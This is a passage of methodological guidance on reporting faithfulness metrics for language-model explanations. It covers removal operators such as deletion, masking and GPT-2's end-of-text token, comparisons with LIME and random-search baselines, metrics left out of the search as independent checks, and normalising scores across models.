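*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because measures rest on different assumptions and because conclusions vary between tasks and models. Readers therefore need to know exactly how researchers obtained a score.

Researchers should state which removal operator the metric uses, and which one each explainer uses if it removes features. When the metric uses deletion, a search that optimises for deletion has an extra advantage over LIME if LIME explains the effects of masking. Hase and colleagues avoided this by using the attention mask for both LIME and their searches. They recommend the attention mask or the mask token for ordinary models, and also accept deletion for models trained on reduced inputs. Some models limit the choice, however. Edin and colleagues used the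 mask token where they could, but GPT-2 has none, so they replaced words with its end-of-text token.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts faithfulness metrics by whether the evaluator changes features one at a time or as a set, and by whether the evaluator removes those features or all the others. A report should state these design choices as well as the cut-offs.

An evaluation should report at least one metric that the search did not optimise. Zhou and Shah suggest that a search could maximise several metrics at once, but each metric added to the search stops being an independent check. The metric left out must also differ enough from the optimised ones. The share of words removed before the label changes is a weak check on comprehensiveness, while a test with hidden information is much stronger.

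A search should also have to beat random search with the same number of model runs. Zhou and Shah included a random ranking, but one random ranking is much easier to beat than the best of many. On a 19-word sentence, scoring a complete ranking takes 36 runs, two for each of the 18 cut-offs that affect the comp-suff difference. With 100 beams, their search can use 31,322 runs, enough to score 870 random rankings. Beating LIME doesn't show that a search would beat random search, since random search usually beat LIME on sufficiency in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

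Comparing models requires normalising their scores to the range that each model allows. To estimate this range, Edin and colleagues double the number of beams in their search until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. Five beams were enough for most of their datasets, but news articles required 1,000. A normalised score above 1 or below 0 means that the search missed one of the limits. Since normalisation does not reveal a wrapper, researchers should also report how much confidence each model loses when random words are missing.
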